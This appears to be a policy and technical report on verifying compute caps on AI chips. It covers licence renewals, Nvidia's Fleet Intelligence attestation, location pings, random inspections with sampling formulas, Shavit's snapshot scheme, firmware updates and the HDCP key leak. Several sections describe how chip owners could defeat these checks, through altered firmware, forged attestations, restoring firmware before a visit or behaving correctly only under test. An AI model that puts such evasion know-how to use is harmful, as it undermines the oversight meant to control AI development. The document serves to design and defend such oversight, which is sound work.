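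Petrie's simpler version needs no request from the chip. Each licence has a serial number, and the chip permanently records the numbers it has used, ideally by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each licence used one, 100 fuses would last more than eight years with monthly licences but about three months with daily ones. The regulator could issue a year's licences in advance, but might then hear nothing from the owner all year. Owners could also hoard licences to keep their chips running after an order to halt. A regulator that wants regular contact should therefore prefer one-time numbers.

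### What a missing renewal reveals

Suppose every chip in the declared fleet (the chips whose owner and site the regulator has on record) needs a new licence every 30 days, with a week's grace. If a chip stops renewing, the regulator knows within 37 days. The chip may be idle, destroyed, in someone else's hands, or running without a licence because somebody has broken its lock. A lag of 37 days is short enough for a forbidden run on 20,000 H100-class chips, where the tolerable lag was 115 days, but slightly too long for one on 20,000 B200s, where it was 34 days.

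This timing assumes that licences expire by the calendar, which requires a clock the owner cannot turn back. A licence measured in clock cycles doesn't run down while the chip is off, so a late renewal may only mean that the owner had no work for the chip.

A renewal doesn't necessarily prove that the chip exists, either. In the main version of his later off-switch design, Petrie stores no secret on the chip, so the request is just a set of random numbers. An owner who had sold the chip to a smuggler could make up numbers and keep the chip's renewal record up to date. To prevent this, the chip would have to sign each request with its own private key, which the H100 already has.

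Some alarms would be false. If 5% of chips failed or went out of use each year (an assumed rate), the owner of 10,000 chips would miss about 40 renewals in an ordinary month, and the regulator would have to ask about each one.

The main weakness is that missing renewals reveal only careless violators, since a violator has no reason to stop renewing. A chip with a broken licence lock can still generate requests, and its owner can send them with almost no effort. If the training cap is broken instead and the licence lock still works, the chips still need licences, so the owner renews them as usual while their FLOP counters read too low.

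Licences are more useful for stopping a violation than for finding one. Once the regulator learns from another source of a forbidden run, it can refuse to renew the licences, and any chip whose lock still works will stop within 30 days, or within seven if licences are weekly. Nobody has to enter the building, which matters most when a rival state would not let inspectors in.

The regulator could also refuse to license a chip until it attests that it is running the latest firmware. An owner who kept an exploitable version would then lose the use of the chip. Petrie would add a permanent record of the oldest version the chip may run, because otherwise an owner could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely. These measures help against flaws that the maker has found and fixed, but not against an exploit kept secret from the maker.

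### Foster's licensing proposal

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist, wants to make operating licences compulsory. In 2025 Reuters reported that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Congress has yet to pass, kept the tracking but left licensing for further study. Infobae reports that Foster will introduce a stricter bill in 2027, requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

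In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Foster (2025) outlined how this might work. A licence would last six months, for example. Whenever the chip started up, it would compare the expiry date with a protected timer, which he says Nvidia's modules already contain. Six countries would each hold part of the licensing key, and any four could issue a licence together. Foster says renewal could also help enforce other duties. If owners of large clusters had to report what they were doing, an owner who stopped reporting would have to explain why before getting another licence.

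Even a careless violator might go unnoticed for six months, which is longer than the 115 days available for 20,000 H100-class chips. A chip that checks its licence only at start-up could also keep running past the expiry date if its owner never restarted it. Petrie's running allowance avoids that problem.

Foster could not tell from Nvidia's public documents whether its chips have a debugging mode that bypasses secure boot, and he said that exported chips must not have one. If they did, owners could use it to avoid the licence check on every chip of that design.

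### Signed check-ins

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends out far more than a licence request. The company introduced it in December 2025 to help customers manage large numbers of chips. As Nvidia describes it, the customer installs a small program on each server, which reports the chips' usage, power draw, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. Once a day, or on demand, the program also checks each chip's firmware:

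1. The chip takes measurements of its firmware, which work like fingerprints, and signs them with a key that Nvidia has certified.
2. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's verification service.
3. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

If an owner loaded altered firmware to escape a training cap, the chip would fail its next check, provided its root of trust still worked. Detection would take about a day, much less than with monthly licences. However, the firmware check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, including the H100, but cannot verify their firmware.

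A flaw in Nvidia's own firmware would pass attestation, because the measurements would match the official release. If that release miscounted FLOP, every chip running it would still pass. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, also explains that this kind of attestation describes the state in which protected software was launched. An attacker who takes control afterwards may leave that record unchanged.

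The usage data could help in such cases. If 10,000 chips had worked at nearly full load for four months while their counters recorded only small jobs, the regulator would have good reason to investigate. But Nvidia mentions signatures only for the firmware measurements, so an owner who controls the server might be able to falsify the other data before it leaves the building.

Fleet Intelligence launched as an opt-in service that could not change how a chip behaved, according to Converge Digest. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and will verify their identity and location for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.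 It has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

Nvidia designed the requirement to stop smuggling, and it applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It doesn't cover developers that train on chips in their own data centres, or any American company, so it misses some of the owners most likely to break a training cap.

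### Location pings

Foster suggests putting a trusted device, perhaps a locked-down iPhone, inside each data centre to check chips' locations by timing their replies. If a reply arrives within 10 microseconds, the chip is at most a mile away, because light travels about 3 km in that time and the signal has to go there and back. The device could check all the chips at a 100,000-chip site one by one.

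Other proposals use servers outside the data centre, which locate chips less precisely but well enough to rule out a distant country. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

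*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares pings with inventory software, video inspections, mailing chips in for examination and site visits. It judges each method by whether the result is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET favours a central ping system, with site visits to follow up leads. Pings cost less than visits and scale better as the number of chips grows. CSET considers the overall cost feasible but not trivial, and warns that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

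Pings are good at detecting moved chips. Foster mentions a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and approved, but that was empty when Nvidia's staff returned a week or two later. A daily ping would have revealed the move within a day. But if the chips had stayed in Singapore and trained a forbidden model, every reply would have arrived on time. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection about smuggling. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in either case.

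The table shows what each check would report if the owner wanted to hide a violation and kept everything else running normally. It assumes the chip signs its licence requests.

| What has happened | Licence renewals | Daily firmware check | Location ping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone destroyed the chip or switched it off | Stop, usually within 30 days plus grace | Stops within a day | No reply |
| Someone moved the chip, but its rule still works | Continue if the registered owner helps | Passes if the program is still running | Late reply or none |
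| The owner loaded altered firmware | Continue | Fails | Normal |
| The owner is using a flaw in genuine firmware | Continue | Passes | Normal |
| The owner has defeated the root of trust | Continue | May pass with a forged statement | Normal, or forged |

Only one of the fifteen entries would reveal a broken rule on a chip that had not moved. But knowing where the chips are has some indirect value, because inspectors have to find a chip before they can examine it.

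### When one flaw defeats the rule and its check

The last row of the table shows a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables both a rule and the check meant to reveal when the rule fails. Suppose the same firmware counts FLOP, prepares licence requests and reports the chip's condition. Someone who controls that firmware can make the counter read low and have the chip report that nothing is wrong. The regulator might then be worse off than with no check, because the false report would give it a reason to stop looking.

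Shared keys cause the same problem. Gloria Z explains that a signature proves nothing to a remote verifier unless a chain of certificates links it to the chip's maker. Anyone who can obtain a certified key, or make the chip sign a false measurement, can produce an attestation that looks genuine. Researchers forged attestations in 2025.

A designer can estimate the effect of flaws shared by a rule and its check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody can defeat the rule, and the check catches 90% of violations. If the check fails independently of the rule, the chance of an unseen break is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If half of the flaws that defeat the rule also defeat the check, the chance rises to 10% × (50% + 50% × 10%), or 5.5%. Improving the check so that it catches 99% of the other half would reduce this only to 5.05%. When a rule and its check share many flaws, separating them lowers the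 chance of an unseen break far more than making the check more sensitive.

### Separating the parts and keys

The check should run on different hardware from the rule if possible. The H100 partly does this already. According to the Nvidia document that Petrie quotes, a separate security device examines the chip's firmware before letting it start. A similar device could handle check-ins, with its own small program and its own key. It should also take its own measurements. If it only repeated the main firmware's FLOP count, it would sign a false number whenever that count was wrong.

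Different organisations should hold the keys, too. Petrie would let the chipmaker distribute licences but wants regulators to approve them, because the chipmaker has a commercial interest in keeping customers happy. Foster's four-of-six arrangement goes further by splitting the key between countries. If each country had an independent 5% chance of having its part stolen, the chance of at least four parts being stolen would be less than 1 in 10,000. The system would also still work if one or two countries refused to take part.

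A firmware-based design might not provide that protection. Petrie's design stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, where the chipmaker's signature protects it from alteration. Someone who stole the chipmaker's signing key could therefore install firmware that trusted a different licensing key, without help from any of the six countries. Sharing out the licensing key adds little unless the firmware-signing key is equally well protected or the regulator's key is built into the circuit.

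With Fleet Intelligence, the same company, Nvidia, writes the firmware, records the reference measurements, certifies the chips' keys and runs the service that decides whether a chip passes. That may be acceptable when Nvidia is helping customers find faulty equipment. But a regulator relying on the service could not detect a mistake in Nvidia's reference values, or deception by the chip maker like Volkswagen's deception of the EPA.

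Publishing the code only partly solves this. Nvidia has published the program that runs on customers' servers, so outsiders can see what it collects. They cannot audit the hardware in the same way, which Gloria Z considers the biggest problem with using such systems to govern AI. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. An outside body could also verify firmware measurements, but it would still depend on Nvidia's certificates to know that a measurement came from a real chip.

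### Do the checks create new flaws?

Nvidia has argued that built-in controls would make chips less secure. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, called them "permanent flaws" and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that he compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that gave the government built-in access and turned out to have exploitable flaws. Reber prefers several layers of protection, independent testing and the customer's consent. The article adds that security experts generally regard hardware backdoors as untenable.

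The chip industry has mainly objected to cost and feasibility. According to Transformer, trade groups in July 2025 called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "burdensome" and asked Congress to have the technology reviewed first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, said the requirements were untested and possibly unworkable.

Supporters of the Act reply that a location check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, since the chip only has to sign a message with a key it already contains. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, says that working prototypes exist on the H100 and that Nvidia has called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". The group says that demanding the technology be proven worldwide before it is required is a Catch-22. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately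 that they could comply, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's sponsors concede that "no tool is foolproof".

Supporters have the better argument on location checks. Any new code can contain mistakes, but a function that signs a short reply adds little for an attacker to exploit, and it doesn't let anyone stop a chip. Nvidia's requirement to use Fleet Intelligence also makes it harder to claim that tracking is impractical, although the company has not said how well the tool would withstand an owner trying to deceive it.

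Nvidia's warning applies more strongly to licences. A remote kill switch accepts an order to stop, which a hacker might forge. Petrie's design accepts no such order, and the chip stops only when it has gone too long without permission. However, an attacker could still block the permissions. Petrie acknowledges that if someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop permanently. He proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in widely separated places and making licences last long enough to survive a network failure, such as several days.

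The regulator must therefore balance the risk of an outage against how quickly it can stop a violator. If chips renew 30-day licences on evenly spread dates and the licensing service fails for three days, about a tenth of the chips will stop. Letting every chip renew ten days early would prevent this, but a violator whose chips had just renewed could then run them for 40 days after the regulator decided to cut them off.

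## Adding inspections, reference chips and rewards for reports

Licence renewals, firmware checks and location pings all depend on messages from the chip, so an owner with a good enough exploit can falsify them. A regulator can also use checks that do not rely on these messages. To find the flaw, it can test its own chips, pay outsiders to attack them, or require companies to report tampering. To find anyone using the flaw, it can reward insiders who report it or inspect chips at random where they are installed. Looking for the flaw does not reveal who is using it, but it costs less than inspection and gives inspectors something specific to look for.

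### Reference chips

A reference chip is one the regulator keeps to test whether a reported flaw works. If someone claims to have beaten a compute cap, an engineer can apply the method to a reference chip, run a job of known size and see whether the chip's count is too low. The regulator then doesn't have to wait for the chip's maker to confirm the flaw.

The collection should include every generation still in use. A regulator that owned a Zen 5 server, for example, could have tried the attack on AMD's signature check without waiting for AMD to add Zen 5 to its list. The regulator should also buy its chips through ordinary dealers, since a maker that wanted to hide a problem could supply chips without it.

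Testing a rule that depends on how chips work together requires several connected chips. In the flexHEG design, for example, the FLOP total comes from receipts that chips pass to one another. A collection of 100 H100s would cost $3 million at $30,000 each, or 1% of the price of the 10,000 chips that a violator might use.

### Paid testing and bounties

Reference chips are useful only once somebody reports a flaw. To get reports sooner, the regulator can hire a laboratory to attack a new design before it goes on sale, and again whenever better tools appear. Baker and colleagues list such testing among the steps that on-chip verification still needs, and suggest that it could be done by companies, by intelligence agencies or through a NIST contest.

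Testing also helps estimate an attack's one-off cost, F, and its cost per chip, c. The June 2026 text of Huizenga's Chip Security Act would similarly have the Commerce Department study ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. But if a team with $2 million and six months finds nothing, the regulator knows only that F is probably above $2 million, and a state could spend far more.

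A bounty, paid to anyone who reports a flaw, is a weak incentive for someone who could exploit the flaw privately. Suppose a laboratory needs 10,000 chips for a forbidden run. Buying that many chips that the rule doesn't cover would cost about $300 million, if anyone would sell them, so an exploit that frees chips the laboratory already owns could be worth tens of millions of dollars to it. A $1 million bounty would not persuade it to give up the run.

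A finder who has no chips might sell the exploit instead of reporting it. The regulator has to outbid buyers for every usable flaw, because a buyer needs only one. If the regulator bought 30 flaws at $20 million each, it would spend $600 million, and a buyer who found a thirty-first could still break the rule. The seller may also be able to sell the same exploit to several customers while it stays secret, but could collect a bounty only once.

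Bounties work better on people who would not sell to a violator, such as academics and the maker's ordinary customers. Their reports let the maker repair flaws. Bounties also make a private exploit less dependable, because someone else may report the flaw it uses. But outsiders may take years to find the same flaw, so bounties won't meet a short deadline.

### Legal duties to report tampering

Companies often learn of a flaw long before the public does. Google told AMD about a signature-checking flaw in AMD's chips 131 days before the advisory came out. If the law had required AMD to tell a regulator within a week, the regulator would have had about four months before the advisory to test reference chips and choose sites to inspect.

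The Chip Security Act contains a narrower duty, which has changed in successive drafts:

- May 2025: *Chip Security Act* (2025), the text from Rep. Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose a notification requirement.
- August 2025: a draft on file with the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year, and put the duty on everyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips.
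- March 2026: the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The reporting duty was compulsory in this version, but the June text made it optional.

In the March and June texts, the duty to report applies when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. This includes cases where there is evidence that someone has tampered with a chip or tried to. The department must take into account the time a company reasonably needs to check or repair the mechanism before reporting.

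A regulator enforcing compute caps would need a broader clause. The Act is about smuggling, so someone who broke a training cap with a chip that stayed in its approved building might never trigger a report. The wording also seems to require tampering with an actual product, which would leave out a flaw the maker knew about but had not seen anyone use. The June text does not direct the department to apply the rules to chips inside the United States either.

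It is also unclear who would have to report. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes reporting as a duty on chipmakers, but under the June text the department would have to seek public comment on which categories of people the duty should cover. According to Eastland, the bill changed little in the defence negotiations, so the final text may not settle the question.

For a compute rule, the reporting duty should cover any flaw that could defeat the rule, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and should set a deadline measured in days. But the regulator would then hold a list of flaws that makers had not yet repaired, and anyone who stole the list could exploit them.

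### Rewards for insiders

Employees may know that their company is breaking a rule even if no outsider knows of the flaw. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations of American export controls. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says a whistleblower whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected. The bill would also provide confidentiality, bar employers from retaliating, and require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

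The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill was not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported as cleared for the defence package.

The violator's fine pays for an award of this kind, which avoids the main weakness of a bounty. A $100 million fine would yield $10 million to $30 million for the informant, and the regulator would not have to outbid anyone. But the award would not work against a state that refused to pay the fine. The law would also need to cover breaking a compute cap, which is not an export violation.

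The 60-day limit also works better for investigating smuggling than training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 B200s lasts 64 days, so even if someone reported it on the first day, it could be almost over before an investigation opened.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. If 20 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 5% chance per year of reporting it (an assumed rate), the chance of a report would be 64% within a year but 22% within 90 days. A careful violator would tell fewer people and choose those least likely to talk.

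### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can look for violations without waiting for anyone to talk. Suppose that owners are using a break on a share f of the declared fleet, and that the inspector's test recognises such a chip with chance s. A chip picked at random then has a chance f × s of exposing the violation, and a chance 1 − f × s of not doing so. If the inspector tests n chips, the chance that all of them fail to expose it is (1 − f × s)^n. So:

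chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − f × s)^n

The table gives the number of chips needed for a 95% chance of detection.

| Share of chips broken (f) | Perfect test (s = 1) | Test that recognises half (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. At f = 10%, an inspector needs to test 29 chips whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million. For a small fleet, the formula slightly overstates the number of tests needed, because the inspector never tests the same chip twice. If 10 chips in a fleet of 10,000 are broken, about 2,590 tests are enough.

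This favours the regulator when the violation is large. Because f is the share of chips on which someone has used the break, a laboratory that uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run has an f of 10%. But f may be tiny even when every chip has the flaw.

A violator can also lower s. If a chip spends a tenth of its time on the forbidden run and the test detects only what the chip is doing at that moment, s is 0.1 and the inspector needs to test 299 chips instead of 29. If the run is over and has left no trace, s is zero, and no number of inspections will find it. Inspections therefore work poorly on chips that keep no records, even if those chips apply their rule correctly.

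Honest owners' chips will sometimes fail the test too. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound chips, an inspector who tests 299 of them has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors therefore need a slower second test to confirm a result before anyone cuts off the power.

### How long inspections take to find a break

Suppose that inspectors make a round every R days and that each round has a chance q of exposing a violation. If the violation starts at a random point between two rounds, the wait for the first one averages R/2 days. The average number of rounds needed is 1/q, so there are on average 1/q − 1 further rounds, each R days apart:

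mean lag = R/2 + R(1/q − 1) = R(1/q − 1/2)

With monthly rounds (R = 30) and q = 0.6, the mean lag is 35 days.

A designer should not compare that average directly with the tolerable lag. For a run on 20,000 B200s, the tolerable lag was 34 days, which is close to the average, but the chance of catching the run in time is only about 63% because usually one round, and occasionally two, falls within 34 days. It is better to choose the deadline first and then make q high enough to meet it. At f = 10%, testing 9 chips per round with a perfect test gives a q of about 61%, and testing 29 gives 95%.

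The formula also assumes that the violator doesn't plan around the visits. If inspectors come on fixed dates, a violator can start the day after they leave, which raises the mean lag to R/q, or 50 days in this example. Completely random visits that average one every 30 days also give a mean lag of 50 days, because a long gap can follow any visit, but they keep the owner from knowing when to hide the evidence.

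Finally, the formula treats each round of testing as independent. But if the violator has a trick that fools the test, it will probably work every month, and the test may never reveal the failure.

### Shavit's sampling scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, offers the best-known plan for giving inspectors something to find. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model. The scheme works as follows:

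1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of that copy, and can keep it on the chip where the owner cannot alter it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for physical tampering.
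4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides check it together, using methods that should keep the data and the model confidential.
5. From the transcript, the inspector can work out how much compute the run used.

Nothing has to leave the chip until an inspector arrives, so the scheme can work alongside silent enforcement. The inspector can also compare the compute in the transcript with the total on the chip's FLOP counter. If the counter shows much less, either the counter is broken or someone has tampered with it.

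Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip used for 30 days then has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot, and this probability is s in the sampling formula. The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of catching a year-long run on chips as fast as an H100 working at full speed.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year, fleet of 100,000 | Inspections a year, fleet of 10 million |
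|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 (projected model) | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 (projected model) | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The last row follows from the sampling formula. The run uses 4,030 of 100,000 chips, so f is about 4% and f × s is about 3.8%. Roughly 60 inspections then give a 90% chance of at least one detection. For a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

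Those figures are encouraging, but the inspections may catch the run up to 30 days after it ends, which is too late to prevent the harm. Snapshots from before the run crosses the cap cannot prove a violation, because the owner could still have stopped in time. Shavit proposes setting the inspection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and sampling continuously. For example, owners might have to declare every run above a tenth of the cap. An inspector who found an undeclared run at 20% of the cap could then report a violation while most of the run was still ahead.

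Several owners could also split a run. If ten owners, each with 100,000 chips, contribute 1,000 apiece, f falls from 10% to 1%, and testing 29 chips at one owner has only a 25% chance of a hit. Shavit suggests treating all owners' chips as one fleet. Testing 29 chips at each of the ten owners restores the chance to about 95%, but inspectors have to visit every owner.

The snapshots depend on firmware, so an exploit that disables the compute cap may also disable them. Missing snapshots would be easy to notice across several chips. An uncompromised chip in constant use has a 5% chance of showing no snapshot for 30 days, but the chance that ten such chips all show none is about one in ten trillion. A more sophisticated exploit would instead record snapshots of some permitted job, so the check would fail along with the rule.

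Later work has focused on these gaps. Baker and colleagues propose separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips, so the evidence does not come from the chip's own firmware. Owners could attach some versions to existing chips. But they list detecting data and code designed to fake a transcript as an open problem, along with confirming from intercepted data that a cluster ran only the job its owner claimed. In 2026, Ansari still placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

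### What an inspector can test on the spot

Shavit would let inspectors either visit the data centre or have chips sent to a neutral site, which an owner with secrets to protect might prefer. Some tests can practically be done beside the rack, but others need a laboratory.

| What the inspector wants to know | On the spot | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the registered chip? | Read the serial number on the package and from the chip | Check that nobody has altered the stored number |
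| Has anyone opened it? | Examine the seals and packaging | Open the chip and look for probing or edited circuits |
| What firmware is it running? | Request a signed measurement | Read the stored firmware directly |
| Does the rule still work? | Run a job of known size and compare the count, or order a halt | Try known exploits and search for new ones |
| Does the circuit match the approved design? | Not possible | Scan the layout and compare it with the design |

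The counter test is fairly quick, since a job of 10^18 FLOP takes about 17 minutes at 10^15 FLOP per second. Comparing a scanned layout with the design is much harder, and Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem.

Laboratory tests that destroy the chip also add the cost of replacing it. At $30,000 per chip, that would be $870,000 for 29 chips and about $90 million for 2,995. A regulator would probably test most chips on the spot and send only a few, including any that looked suspicious, to the laboratory.

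Physical examination is best at detecting physical attacks. Shavit argues that most of these damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the packaging shows signs of opening. But a firmware exploit leaves the seals and circuits intact, so the inspector would have to find it in the chip's software or logs.

### Chips missing from the register

Inspectors can draw a random sample only from chips they know about. If an owner declares 90,000 chips and uses another 10,000 for the forbidden run, f is zero among the declared chips, and testing all 90,000 would find nothing.

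Shavit would track chips from the few factories that make them, so that each one has a known owner from the start. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The department could demand the information it needs for this from companies that make, sell or ship the chips. Rehman, who describes herself as having no legal experience, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. She has a point, since nobody can draw a fair sample of chips without such a record. But a record of exports would leave out chips in American data centres.

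Inspectors can also pick racks at random and look up each chip in the register. If a tenth of the chips at a site are unregistered, checking 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Owners should have to hand over failed chips. Otherwise, an owner of 100,000 chips could falsely report 5% of them as failed each year and hide 10,000 working chips in about two years.

None of these measures finds a secret site. Power draw, satellite images and market signals may suggest where one is, but they cannot show whether its chips are obeying a rule. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already gone on sale by 2023, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to find many of them or add the necessary security features. Sampling cannot reliably detect runs small enough to use only those chips.

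### Settings restored before a visit

An owner who expects inspectors can reload the genuine firmware before they arrive. The Chip Security Act would count "periodic" on-site audits as a security mechanism. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move the evidence. She is right, but short notice works better against moving equipment than against changing software. Removing 10,000 chips from a building takes days, while restarting them with different firmware might take less than an hour. Inspectors need longer than that to travel to the site and get through the gate.

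The better remedy is a record that the owner cannot erase. Shavit suggests that chips attest to their firmware well before an inspection, so that a last-minute change would be obvious. A silent chip could instead keep a counter that goes up whenever the firmware changes and can never go down. O'Gara and colleagues include such counters among the components of a secure design. An inspector who found that 10,000 chips had all changed firmware the previous night would have reason to investigate.

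Neither record helps if the exploit works on genuine firmware and exists only in the chip's working memory, because restarting the chip removes it. Inspectors should therefore require sampled chips to keep running until they are examined. Sending a chip to a neutral site means switching it off, and Shavit would let owners remove storage drives first, so some evidence might never reach the site.

### Behaviour that changes under test

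An exploit could also let the counter work correctly only during tests, as Volkswagen's software did with emission controls. The regulator can make its tests harder to recognise by varying the size and type of the jobs and making them resemble real training.

In a stronger check, the inspector picks one of the owner's recent jobs at random, repeats part of it on reference chips and compares the FLOP counts. An exploit cannot detect which job will be tested, because the inspector chooses only after the job has run. The owner would have to allow its code and data onto machines that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues propose small, jointly guarded clusters for this kind of comparison. However, the inspector can choose only from recorded jobs, so an owner who left the forbidden run out of the records could pass unless the inspector also checked that the recorded jobs accounted for all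 of the chips' working time.

Shavit notes that a chipmaker could also help an owner cheat by creating firmware with a hidden way to turn off the logging. Reference chips with the same firmware would contain the same backdoor, but they would behave correctly unless someone knew how to trigger it. Outside experts could examine the source code and confirm that the chips run exactly that code. They would still miss a backdoor in the circuit until someone can reliably compare a finished chip with its design.

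A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The regulator would then know on the day of the refusal that something was wrong, but not whether a forbidden run was under way or how much of it remained.

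## Combining the checks and planning the response: a worked example

A regulator that detects a violation still has to stop it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to check on exported chips and their users, and notes that none of them enforces compliance by itself. A regulator that has learned of a forbidden training run can update the chips' firmware, change keys, withhold licences, close the site or replace the chips. The first three work through the chip, so the flaw that let the violator break the rule may also stop them from working.

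### Updating the firmware

*Part II* of a three-part study of flexHEG (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a chip already in use would accept a new rule or a repair. The guarantee processor checks the signatures on an update against a list of approved signers and installs it only if enough of them have signed, say four out of six. Rollback protection then prevents the owner from going back to the older version. Some changes can require more signatures than others. A regulator should decide in advance how many an urgent repair needs, because collecting them delays the response.

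An owner can still decline to install the update. Each licence can therefore specify the oldest firmware version the chip may run, and a chip with older firmware stops working. The owner can then ignore an update only until the current licence expires. With three-month licences, that is long enough to finish a 64-day run on 20,000 B200s. Weekly licences would reduce the delay to a week at most, but would mean more work for everyone. A one-way link could carry licences into an isolated data centre without letting any data out.

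If licences count clock cycles, an owner can also save up cycles on idle chips and run them longer after the regulator stops issuing licences. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to catch this, but a silent chip sends no reports.

Whether a forced update works depends on where the flaw is. If only the FLOP counter is faulty, the licence check still works and the chip stops until its owner installs the repair. If the licence check is faulty, the chip can keep running old firmware on an expired licence. An owner who has defeated the root of trust can load any firmware and make the chip report whichever version the regulator wants.

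The maker could also create a permanent weakness by trying to protect owners. To guard against a regulator that goes too far, Petrie and Aarne consider a minimal version of the rules that would slow the chip somewhat but that no later update could remove. They acknowledge that nobody could fix a flaw in that version without the users' cooperation.

The regulator also cannot rely on sending an order to stop. Petrie notes that no "off" signal reliably reaches a chip in an unknown place if its owner has shielded it and disconnected it from the internet.

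### How changing keys failed for HDCP

HDCP, which Intel invented, encrypts high-definition video on the cable between devices such as a Blu-ray player and a television, and lets each device check that the other is licensed. As Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains, every device contains its own public and private key. The licensing authority calculates the private key from the public one, using a single master key that nobody else should know.

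The designers had planned for stolen device keys. According to the trade publication Cablefax, Intel could revoke a compromised device's credentials, and new discs and broadcasts would carry the list of revoked keys needed to lock the device out. The designers had no such remedy for a stolen master key.

Reports that the master key was online first appeared on 14 September 2010, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Intel confirmed two days later that the key was genuine. Anyone could now generate valid keys for an unlicensed device, and revoking those keys would achieve little because the device's maker could generate more. Crosby and colleagues (2001) had warned of this in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. The authority could not simply switch to a new master key either, because two devices can connect only if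 their private keys come from the same master key. New devices would not have worked with the ones people already owned.

TechSpot reported that Intel expected its several hundred licensees to keep using HDCP and pointed to American copyright law as a remedy against devices that exploited the key. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* adds that Intel's spokesman did not believe anyone could use the key in software alone. But Mason (2010) reported in *Software HDCP workaround released* that by 30 September, researchers at Stony Brook University had written software that decrypted full high-definition video in real time on an ordinary PC. The lasting remedy was a new protocol, HDCP version 2, which the analysis *Reposted* (2012) describes as having standard encryption, certificates and its own revocation list.

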